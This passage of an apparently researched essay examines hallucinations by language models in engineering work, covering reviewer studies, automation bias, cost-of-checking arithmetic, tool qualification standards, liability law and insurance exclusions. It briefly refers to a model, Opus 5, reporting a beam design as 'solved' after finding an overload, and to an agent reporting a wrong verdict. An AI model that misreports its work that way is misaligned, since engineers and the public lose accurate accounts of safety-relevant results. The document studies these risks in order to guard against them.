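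About half of the facts were still wrong, judging by the precision figure. Yet five mechanical engineers, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed 100 answers and gave CoVe-RAG+ an average of 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Either the automatic measure is too strict or the engineers missed many errors. Joseph does not establish which. The underlying models, Mistral 7B and a version of LLaMA 2, are also very old now.

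Joseph traces 12% of the remaining errors to vague questions, 8% to outdated standards among the retrieved documents, and 6% to misread CAD data. These three causes account for only about a quarter of the errors. Those from outdated standards are particularly hard for the system to catch because it checks the claim against the same old document and confirms it.

In *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026) studied a narrower task with more recent models. Their system recommends software for jobs such as designing circuit boards and is allowed to recommend only the 82 tools in its database. They made 6,912 calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and counted every recommended name that was not in the database. The figures below are averages over each generation's standard models.

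| What the prompt included | Names not on the list, January 2026 models | Names not on the list, February 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Database records of relevant tools | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| The 82 names and an order to use no others | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| A fixed answer form (JSON) | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| All three additions | 6.8% | 7.5% |

Retrieval helped, but a plain list of permitted tool names helped more. With all three additions, the share of named tools that were not on the list fell from 59–74% to 3.3–14.9%, depending on the model. Letting the models reason for longer did not reduce it further. About half of the answers still included at least one unlisted tool, because a single answer could name more than a dozen.

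The fixed form alone made results worse for every model. Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that an empty field for a tool's name pushes the model to enter something, but they did not test a form that allowed "unknown".

The study counts any name outside the list as a hallucination, though most of these names were not false. A check of the 197 most common ones found none that a model had invented. Real products missing from the database made up 59% of these mentions, slight variations on listed names made up 23%, and the rest were vague labels. The study therefore shows that models can learn to stay within a list, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about invented products. A program could also compare each name with the database after the model has answered and remove any that are not in it. Neither method ensures that the recommended tool is right for the job.

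### How many errors engineers and students find

In a January 2026 survey of 403 American engineers and engineering students, reported by R&D World, 88.8% of those who used AI said they trusted its results only with verification. Verifying is sensible, but it only works if they can find the errors.

The most direct test comes from a class at Georgia Tech. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, gave 30 students a circuit design by ChatGPT o1 that contained three errors, and told them to find, explain and correct all the errors. Eleven students found all three, and seven found none.

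The circuit had to reduce reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and the load without doing useful work. The load used a constant 50 watts, but its reactive power varied between −36 and 60 volt-amperes reactive (VAr). The designer could add an inductor and a capacitor that switches on and off. ChatGPT chose values that cancelled the reactive power exactly at the two extremes, which left as much as 48 VAr in between. Values that cancelled it at −12 and 36 VAr would have left at most 24 VAr anywhere in the range.

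The utility in the problem charged according to the worst power factor, the useful share of the power the circuit draws:

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{50^2+48^2}} = 0.72 \qquad\qquad \frac{50}{\sqrt{50^2+24^2}} = 0.90$$

ChatGPT's design scored 0.72, and the best design scored 0.90. Most of ChatGPT's arithmetic was right, so a student who only checked the calculations would have missed the bad strategy. ChatGPT also misstated the largest remaining reactive power and claimed that no other design with one inductor and one capacitor could do better.

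In 2023, most of Talkington and Molzahn's students found the errors in similar work by GPT-4. The problems were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a better model can leave errors that are harder to find. Students aren't necessarily worse off with better models, though, because Talkington and Molzahn report that o3, the next model, did much better on all the problems.

These students knew that the solution was wrong, and their marks depended on finding out why. A busy engineer reading a model's report has neither advantage, but does have more experience. In a 2026 case study, *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, a designer noticed that an AI's plausible wiring plan for a home heat pump left out electrical code requirements. The case shows that a competent reviewer can catch an omission, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers do.

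Engineers can also trust a model too little. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025), 90 participants chose between pairs of jet-engine brackets, using graphs of each bracket's weight and how far it bent under load. A simulated AI recommended the better bracket, the worse one or, when the two were about equal, an arbitrary one. When one bracket was clearly better, participants followed the AI's advice less than expected and often did worse as a result. Showing them a similar example to explain the recommendation made no difference.

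There is less evidence on teams. Nandy and colleagues cite an earlier truss-design experiment in which AI assistance seemed to hurt teams that were already performing well. It is not clear from this whether those teams followed bad advice or just lost time on it.

### Expertise, time pressure and effort

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem the machine did not flag. The best measurements of how people respond to wrong advice come from medicine.

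*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

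Other studies have found much weaker effects. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested people on tasks they knew little about. For example, online workers judged whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 3.9% of West Point cadets switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice, compared with 9.0% of the general public.

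Time pressure may affect the size of the errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). This happened about as often under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth. The 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, so the 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' figures.

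The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. Engineers will presumably skip a check more often when it means redoing a fatigue analysis, which may take a day, than when it means looking up a yield strength, which takes a minute.

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer seems to reduce overreliance. Explanations also seem to help if they make the answer easier to check than the problem is to solve, but otherwise they can make people rely on the AI even more. Deciding first doesn't always work, though. One of the Georgia Tech students solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, made the same mistake, and then didn't know how to proceed.

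### Reviews of AI-written hazard analyses

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could hurt people, so its worst error is often leaving one out. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reviewer has to think of the missing hazard to catch the error.

In *ARGOS* (2026), three reviewers with a background in safety-critical systems rated 108 AI-written hazard scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. For a robot that delivers hot water, one standard prompting method repeated the risk of slipping six times but missed conflicts between parts of the system. The reviewers called the repetitive scenarios "Correct Nonsense". The ARGOS method did find such conflicts, for example that an emergency stop can make the robot spill the water. Language models scored the same scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers did.

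Models can also find hazards that people miss. *Beyond Words* (2024) found that human experts analysed risks in mission-critical systems more accurately than the models of the time, but the models' analyses were more comprehensive. Models with retrieval added valid risks to the reference answer in 52% of the scenarios, and the experts never did. This supports having an expert list the risks first and then using a model to extend the list.

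The software around the model can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examined AI tools for hazard analysis using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions and missing controls as well as broken parts. It identified hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors. The second hazard resembles Opus 5's "solved" beam, where the system also found a problem but released the result anyway.

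### Testing people and models together

None of these studies measures how many errors remain after an engineer and a current model have both reviewed a real design. A convincing test would need to measure how often they miss the same errors. Suppose the engineer misses 30% of errors and the model misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 6% of the errors get past both. If the engineer misses every error the model misses, 20% get past both, and the engineer's review adds nothing to the model's.

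The engineer's miss rate may also change after seeing the model's review. If the engineer checks less carefully after reading "solved" and misses 60% of the errors that the model missed, 12% of all errors remain. The test should compare engineers who work alone, engineers who see the model's review first, and engineers who record their own verdict before seeing it. The model should also review the same designs alone.

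Most of the designs should be sound, because a reviewer at work may see dozens of good reports for each bad one and become less alert. The Georgia Tech students, by contrast, knew that their solution contained errors. Including sound designs also reveals false alarms, which would have exposed GPT-6-Luna at once. The planted errors should include omissions and range from trivial to dangerous. Their margins should be known, as they were for the beams, so that missing a 0.3% violation counts less than missing a 30% one. Some engineers should work against a deadline, and the results should include everyone's hours, because a slow review that catches everything may cost more than a second independent engineer.

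Researchers would need about 360 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a combined miss rate of 6% from one of 12%. If one design in ten contains an error, each group would need 3,600 reviews, or 60 engineers reviewing 60 designs each. In practice they would need somewhat more, because some engineers are consistently better at catching errors than others.

The main result should be the number of errors left in the designs the team approves, not the number someone mentioned along the way. Opus 5 mentioned the overloaded beam, which counts as catching it by the second measure.

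## How engineers decide what must be verified

The two sides disagree less about practice than their language suggests. The people who defend hallucination as a source of ideas don't want it in answers to factual questions, and the safety engineers who warn about it mostly want their colleagues to keep using AI. Many on both sides could accept that a team may use unverified output where an error would do little harm and somebody will catch it, but must not rely on it anywhere else. It is hard to decide which uses meet those conditions.

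### Rating a use by autonomy and impact

In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) rate each use of a language model on two scales, autonomy and impact. Autonomy has four levels. The model may help with a person's own work, suggest options that a person must approve, carry out a task while a person watches, or act without supervision. Impact is low if an error does little harm or is easy to undo, medium if it can spread into later steps, and high if it directly affects the design or safety of the product.

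The two ratings together give one of four levels of risk. At the lowest level, a team can use the model unmodified if a person checks that the output is plausible. At the highest, the team needs comprehensive validation, a fallback and a structured safety argument like those engineers write for other critical systems.

One example from Otten and colleagues is a tool that checks the wording of requirements and suggests improvements. They rate the impact as medium because a bad suggestion could affect later decisions. They rate the risk as low because an engineer must approve every change, and they expect the engineer to notice deviations immediately. That expectation seems optimistic, given how many errors the Georgia Tech students missed even when they were looking for them.

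Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, also sort uses by autonomy and impact, but they add the "observability" of the model's output, which is useful if it captures how easily a person can see a mistake. A missing screw hole may be as serious as a missing hazard, but only the missing screw hole is obvious from a drawing. They also warn against rejecting the tools without good reason, a risk that a grid of dangers can hide.

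### Whether an early concept can wait for its check

The main objection to the conditional position is that an early concept can determine later choices before anyone checks it. Otten and colleagues seem to share some of this concern. They rate creating design proposals as medium risk and require explicit validation, so they do not automatically exempt ideation.

Suppose the team designing the bicycle bracket likes the adhesive film and puts off checking whether it will hold. The designer leaves out the screw holes, the sales department promises a retailer a bracket for tenants who can't drill, and the buyer orders thin wall plates because the film spreads the load. Eight months later, the film slips in a test. Although the idea took only two minutes to read, the team can't drop it now without dropping most of the product. The NASA estimates of rising repair costs reflect the same effect.

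There seems to be no study of how often this happens with AI-generated concepts, and teams get attached to human ideas too. Still, the objection is a good reason to check a concept before the team makes its first real commitment to it. Before anyone designs around the film, somebody could hang a weight from a sample for a week, which costs almost nothing. A film that holds might still fail within ten years, but one that slips can be ruled out.

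### The expected loss from one unchecked value

For errors with a price, a team can estimate whether a check is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a value is wrong, $m$ the chance that a wrong value gets past review, $C$ the cost if it does, and $K$ the cost of any extra checking. The expected cost of using the value is

$$E = p\,m\,C + K$$

As an invented example, suppose a value has a 1% chance of being wrong, the ordinary review misses 20% of wrong values, and one that gets through costs $10 million. This is a realistic scale for a large project. According to NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), a summary of a survey of insurers by the National Society of Professional Engineers and two other bodies, project owners often want engineers to carry $5 million to $10 million of cover or more. The expected loss is

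$$0.01 \times 0.20 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$20{,}000$$

for each value. If an independent check costs $500 and cuts the misses to 1%, the expected loss falls to $1,000, or $1,500 including the check. The check therefore saves $18,500 on average.

The same check would be a waste of money on a cheap mistake:

| Cost if a wrong value gets through | Expected cost with ordinary review | Expected cost with the extra check |
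|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2 | $500 |
| $100,000 | $200 | $510 |
| $263,000 | $526 | $526 |
| $10,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,500 |

With these probabilities, the check pays for itself only when an error would cost more than about $263,000. This calculation illustrates the conditional position. A bad idea on a list costs a few dollars of reading time, so it isn't worth spending $500 to verify it at that stage.

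The second check needs to be independent of the first. To cut the misses from 20% to 1%, it must catch 95% of the errors that the first check missed. If both reviewers rely on the same model or the same outdated data sheet, the second might catch only half of those errors, and the expected cost would be $10,500 instead of $1,500.

The cost $C$ must also be an average over all the wrong values that get through, because many of them do no harm. If only one in 20 leads to the $10 million loss, the average is $500,000. The check is still worthwhile, but the expected cost falls only from $1,000 to $550.

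### Where the sum breaks down

The first difficulty is that nobody knows $p$ for a new use of a language model, and few teams have measured $m$. This doesn't matter when $10 million is at stake, because the check saves more than it costs whether the chance of error is 0.1% or 10%. With $100,000 at stake, the check is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above about 2.6%, so a team that can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 5% can't use the calculation to decide.

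The calculation is most dangerous when a team uses it to justify skipping a check. Suppose a team claims that its model gets only one value in 10,000 wrong. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, the team would need to test about 30,000 values with no errors, all similar to those it will use in practice. It may have to repeat the test when the developer releases a new model. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to measure how mature a use of a model is.

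Averages can also mislead a firm that can't afford the rare bad outcome. In the example, the $20,000 is the average loss from a one-in-500 chance of losing $10 million, and a firm with $5 million of insurance would not survive many such losses. The risk also grows with the number of values in a project. If 1,000 values each have that one-in-500 chance, there is an 86% chance that at least one wrong value gets through. With the extra check, the chance is still almost 10%.

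When a mistake could kill somebody, the team would have to put a price on a death to calculate the expected loss. Governments do something similar when they compare road improvements, but the same public bears both the costs and the risks. A firm that skips a check saves the $500 while a maintenance worker or a child standing under the bracket bears the risk, and a low expected loss doesn't justify imposing that risk on them. Engineers in safety-critical industries therefore use rules that base the amount of checking on how badly a failure could hurt people.

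### How carmakers and aircraft makers decide whether to trust a tool

Engineers relied on software long before language models, so they already have procedures for deciding when to trust its output. In one formal procedure, called tool qualification, a team decides how far it may trust a tool without further checks. The best-known versions come from the car and aircraft industries.

ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under this standard, a team rates each use of a tool in two ways, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* summarizes. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that the tool could not possibly introduce a safety-relevant error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team is highly confident that the rest of its process will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if it is moderately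 confident, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give the tool confidence level, or TCL:

| | Errors very likely caught (TD1) | Errors fairly likely caught (TD2) | All other cases (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible effect on safety (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Possible effect on safety (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool needs qualification for uses rated TCL2 or TCL3, but not for those rated TCL1. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that most tools are TI2, so the level usually depends on how well the team can catch errors. It also depends on the use, so one program can have different levels in the same project.

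The table leaves out how often the tool makes mistakes. A program that is wrong once in a million times gets the same level as one that is wrong once in ten if nobody would notice either error. Engineers can therefore classify a language model without knowing its error rate, which is the hardest number to find. The team considers the severity of possible harm later, when it chooses a qualification method. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification*, the recommended methods depend on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a rating from A to D of how much risk reduction a function needs.

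Siemens describes TCL1 as a "high level of confidence", but that confidence is in the process around the tool, not in the tool itself. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* warns that a team should not rely on the correctness of a TCL1 tool and must manually verify everything it produces. The warning is right, except that manual checking is stricter than the table requires, since a good automated test can catch errors too.

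For aircraft software, the equivalent documents are DO-178C and its tool supplement, DO-330. A team must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if the team doesn't verify the tool's output. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) likewise states that an organization has to qualify a tool if it wants to use the output without full manual verification.

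How strictly a tool must be qualified depends on what it does and how dangerous a software failure would be. The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. TQL-1 applies to a tool that generates code for the most critical software, called level A, because the tool's mistakes could end up in the aircraft. The rules are looser for a tool that automates a verification step and lets the team drop other work, because it could miss an error but not create one. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) reports that such a tool needs TQL-4 for software at the two most critical levels and TQL-5 below that.

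### Applying both standards to the bracket

The reasoning in both standards also applies to a bicycle bracket, although the bracket is outside their scope. It has no electronics and isn't an aircraft part. Suppose one language model suggests concepts and another writes the load calculation for the arm.

| Use of the model | What engineers do with the output | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
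| Suggests concepts | Calculate and test the concept they choose | TCL1 | No qualification |
| Writes the load calculation | Look up every value and recalculate | TCL1 | No qualification |
| Writes the load calculation | Skim it for anything odd | TCL2 or TCL3 | Qualification |
| Writes the load calculation | Use it as it is | TCL3 | Qualification |

The model that suggests the bracket concept can affect safety, since a bad concept might lead to a bad bracket. It still needs no qualification as long as the engineers use only the concept, because they would do the same calculations and tests if a colleague had suggested it. If they also copy a yield strength from its answer into a calculation, they are using the model as a source of data. They are also relying on it for more than a concept if they ask for every way the bracket could fail and test only for the failures listed. Any failure missing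 from the list would then go untested, and later steps would be unlikely to reveal the omission.

Whether an error in the load calculation is caught depends on which check the team uses. The 5 mm arm from the earlier example passes only because the model gave a false yield strength. A second engineer who looks up the alloy in the supplier's certificate will find the error, but hanging 32 kg from a prototype may not reveal it. The stress would reach 314 MPa, only 5% above the true yield strength, and the arm would spring back with a permanent bend far too slight to see. The load test therefore would not justify TD1 for this error.

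"High confidence" in ISO 26262 is a judgement, and teams using language models might claim it only because an engineer will read the output. The experiments on reviewers suggest that reading is often not enough to catch errors. A team could give its judgement some basis by planting a few errors in real calculations and counting how many its reviewers find.

### First attempts to classify language models

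If a team can't reliably catch a model's errors, it has to qualify the model, which looks difficult. ISO 26262 offers four methods: confidence from earlier use, evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development of the tool to a safety standard. Earlier use provides little confidence when a new version replaces the model every few months. Evaluating how the tool was built and developing it to a safety standard both depend on the developer, and developers don't appear to train general-purpose models to any vehicle safety standard. The remaining method is validation, which may need thousands of test cases.

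*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) notes that the user of a tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, although the supplier can help with documents and test reports. The qualification is valid only for a specific application. A carmaker that qualified a model to calculate bracket loads could not then use it to write brake software under the same qualification.

Recent proposals therefore mostly add checks around the model. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes automotive software tools that use AI to design the architecture, write code and tests, and review the work. Slotosch classifies every AI tool under ISO 26262 and validates its output with conventional methods, such as analysing the code without running it and measuring how much of it the tests exercise. These methods catch certain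 faults in code very well but are less likely to catch a wrong requirement, because the code can implement it perfectly.

ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), a set of workshop slides, includes an example classification report for agents based on language models. The risks it lists include an agent overlooking an error in the software requirements, so that the team finds the defect late, and an agent reporting a wrong verdict. The proposed defences are limits on what the agents can do and later steps that would catch the error. The slides also advise against deploying AI when the team cannot classify its risk.

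The consultancy LHP also treats an AI workflow as a tool under ISO 26262, and it requires a record of where each AI-generated document came from. If the session has no date and nobody saved the prompt or the name of the model, the document fails LHP's test even if its content is correct. A saved prompt doesn't correct a wrong number, but if somebody later discovers that a model gets a certain alloy wrong, engineers can use the record to find which other calculations to recheck.

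*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organization, analyses the hazards of the tool and of how people interact with it, and recommends training engineers as well as validating output. All this work is at an early stage. Slotosch calls the toolchain a vision, ELISA's report is an example, and LHP describes its own practice, so there is little evidence of how many errors such checks catch. Nobody seems to have published an account of qualifying a general-purpose language model for a use in which its output isn't verified.

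### Who answers for the work

Tool qualification is common only in a few industries. Elsewhere, the main safeguard is a licensed engineer who signs the design, and professional bodies agree that using AI doesn't reduce that engineer's responsibility. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says that engineers should remain responsible for the final decision and that AI-assisted work must meet the same ethical and safety standards as any other work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, holds licensees completely responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance".

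The legal term in the United States is "responsible charge". According to *Ethics Program 2026*, a set of training slides from North Carolina's transportation department, the state requires engineers to have direct control of the work and full professional knowledge of it. They must also be able to change or reject the work while it is in progress, so a final review alone is not enough, and to answer questions about the decisions behind it. An engineer who can't explain why the bracket's arm is 5 mm thick would fail to meet this rule even if 5 mm were right.

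NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes an engineer who used AI-assisted drafting tools to create design documents and reviewed the design only "at a high level". NSPE's ethics board generally welcomes new technology as long as the engineering is done professionally. But the engineer's review looks inadequate under North Carolina's rule, because an engineer can't gain full knowledge of a design from a quick look.

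The insurers in NSPE's survey compare the model to an intern or a draftsperson whose work the engineer must verify. The engineer is responsible in either case, but a model's mistakes are harder to predict than an intern's, so the comparison is less helpful for deciding how to check the work.

None of this guidance quantifies how much checking is enough. It establishes who is to blame for an error, which gives that person a reason to look for it, but even a highly motivated engineer can miss an error that looks plausible.

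### How firms apply the guidance

The most detailed account of company practice is *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies. It draws on 21 interviews with engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, AI consultants, lawyers and insurers, and licensing officials. The interviews show how informed people think about the problem, but they don't measure how common each practice is.

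The institute reports that many firms have adopted AI through individual experiments, often without comprehensive rules. It recommends that firms list the activities that always need professional review, whether or not AI was used, and have a person check AI-generated engineering work before it influences a decision. This early check also addresses the objection about concepts, because no one has yet built on the output. NSPE's insurers say that firms use AI mainly for drafting, research and preliminary analysis, which roughly matches the conditional position.

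People disagree about how much of an engineer's AI use to document. North Carolina's board wants detailed records that include data inputs and outputs, and LHP wants the prompt and the model's identity. Most of the institute's interviewees would record the engineer's judgement, such as which assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected and why, rather than every exchange with a model. That is surely enough for a brainstorm, but more detailed records seem better for a value that goes into a load calculation. If the value is wrong, the engineer's reasons won't help anyone find other designs that use it.

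Clients seem to care more about the result than the tool. One public infrastructure owner told the institute, "I care whether the answer is right." Some owners still add AI clauses to their contracts, covering matters such as disclosure, confidentiality, approval and sensitive projects. A firm may therefore need different AI rules for two similar bridges.

The interviews also raise a longer-term problem. Young engineers have traditionally developed judgement by doing repetitive calculations and checking drawings, which are the tasks firms now give to AI. If they never learn to do this work, they will be worse at reviewing it in ten years, and the chance of missing an error will rise even if the models don't change. The institute also expects errors to become subtler as models improve. A firm could respond by having junior engineers do some calculations by hand before they see the model's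 version, which takes time but provides an independent check.

### Where liability falls

In the United States, an engineer is usually liable for a design error if the work fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful engineer would have done. The legal and insurance experts the institute interviewed think the liability risk comes from relying on AI output without proper review, not from using AI in itself. The standard could also come to require AI review, since a court might one day ask why a firm did not use one that would have found the mistake.

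European law is stricter for anyone who sells a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, lost personal data and damage to property, except property used only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a week's work on a bad concept.

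Suppose a hallucinated value makes the bracket much too weak, and it snaps under an ordinary bicycle and injures a child. A court would presume that the bracket was defective because it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that its engineers had checked the calculation carefully, or by pointing to a disclaimer on the box. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so that defence would fail if the correct value was in the supplier's certificate.

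It is less clear whether the developer of the language model would also be liable. Under the directive, software, including AI systems, is a product, but information is not. A yield strength in a chatbot's answer looks like information. A file that drives a 3D printer or milling machine is a product if somebody supplies it commercially. A wrong thickness might therefore lead to a claim against the supplier of such a file but not against the developer of a chatbot that gave the same figure in a sentence. A claimant could still argue that the AI system itself was defective, and courts have yet to decide such cases.

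If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A contract can't limit what the injured person receives. People can bring claims up to ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. By then, nobody may be able to run the model that produced the number, which is another reason to save its answers. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court will also presume that the product was defective.

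The directive doesn't cover services as such, and a building is not a product, although a lift inside it is. A consulting engineer who designs a bridge will therefore still mostly face claims under contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back.

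The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new product rules to lead to more claims, partly because they cover software and property damage of any amount. The rules may not take effect everywhere on time. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its own law, injured people there will probably have to rely on the old rules when they sue a company, because a directive binds governments but does not directly bind businesses.

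### What insurance does to the decision

Insurance reduces the firm's share of the expected loss. Suppose insurance pays all but the first $100,000 of the $10 million loss in the earlier example. The firm's own expected cost is $200 per value with the ordinary review and $510 with the $500 check added. If it considered only money, the firm would skip a check that saves $18,500 overall, so insurers have good reason to ask how firms supervise AI-assisted work. NSPE reports that most underwriters don't yet use AI as a criterion when they write policies, but insurers have begun to ask firms about this supervision.

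Some insurers may prefer to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
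| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The last form matters most to a company that sells brackets. If the arm's thickness came from a language model, the insurer could argue that the child's injury arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay. The company could reply that the injury arose from a weak arm that an engineer had approved. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* defines generative AI broadly, as any system that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". That might include some of the surrogate models that engineers use in place of simulations.

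Consulting engineers usually rely on professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance to cover mistakes in their designs. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and other types of policy. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes liability for using AI and even for failing to notice that another party's content came from AI. An engineer whose policy has this exclusion could lose cover for a subcontractor's hallucinated value without having used AI.

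It is not yet clear how many insurers will adopt these exclusions. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies and could leave gaps in cover for work such as design coordination. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt some form of AI exclusion quickly, but thinks some will cover the risk for a higher premium. Older policies may cover AI errors simply because they don't mention them. No major court case has settled how to read the new wording, and most AI lawsuits so far have been about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

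With an exclusion, the firm again bears the whole $10 million, assuming it can pay, so the $500 check is again worth much more than it costs. An exclusion could also lead engineers to hide their use of AI, which would make errors harder to trace. Insurers could get better checking without that side effect by covering AI-assisted work only if someone independently verifies every safety-relevant value. Until policy wording is clearer, a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a design error that began with a language model.
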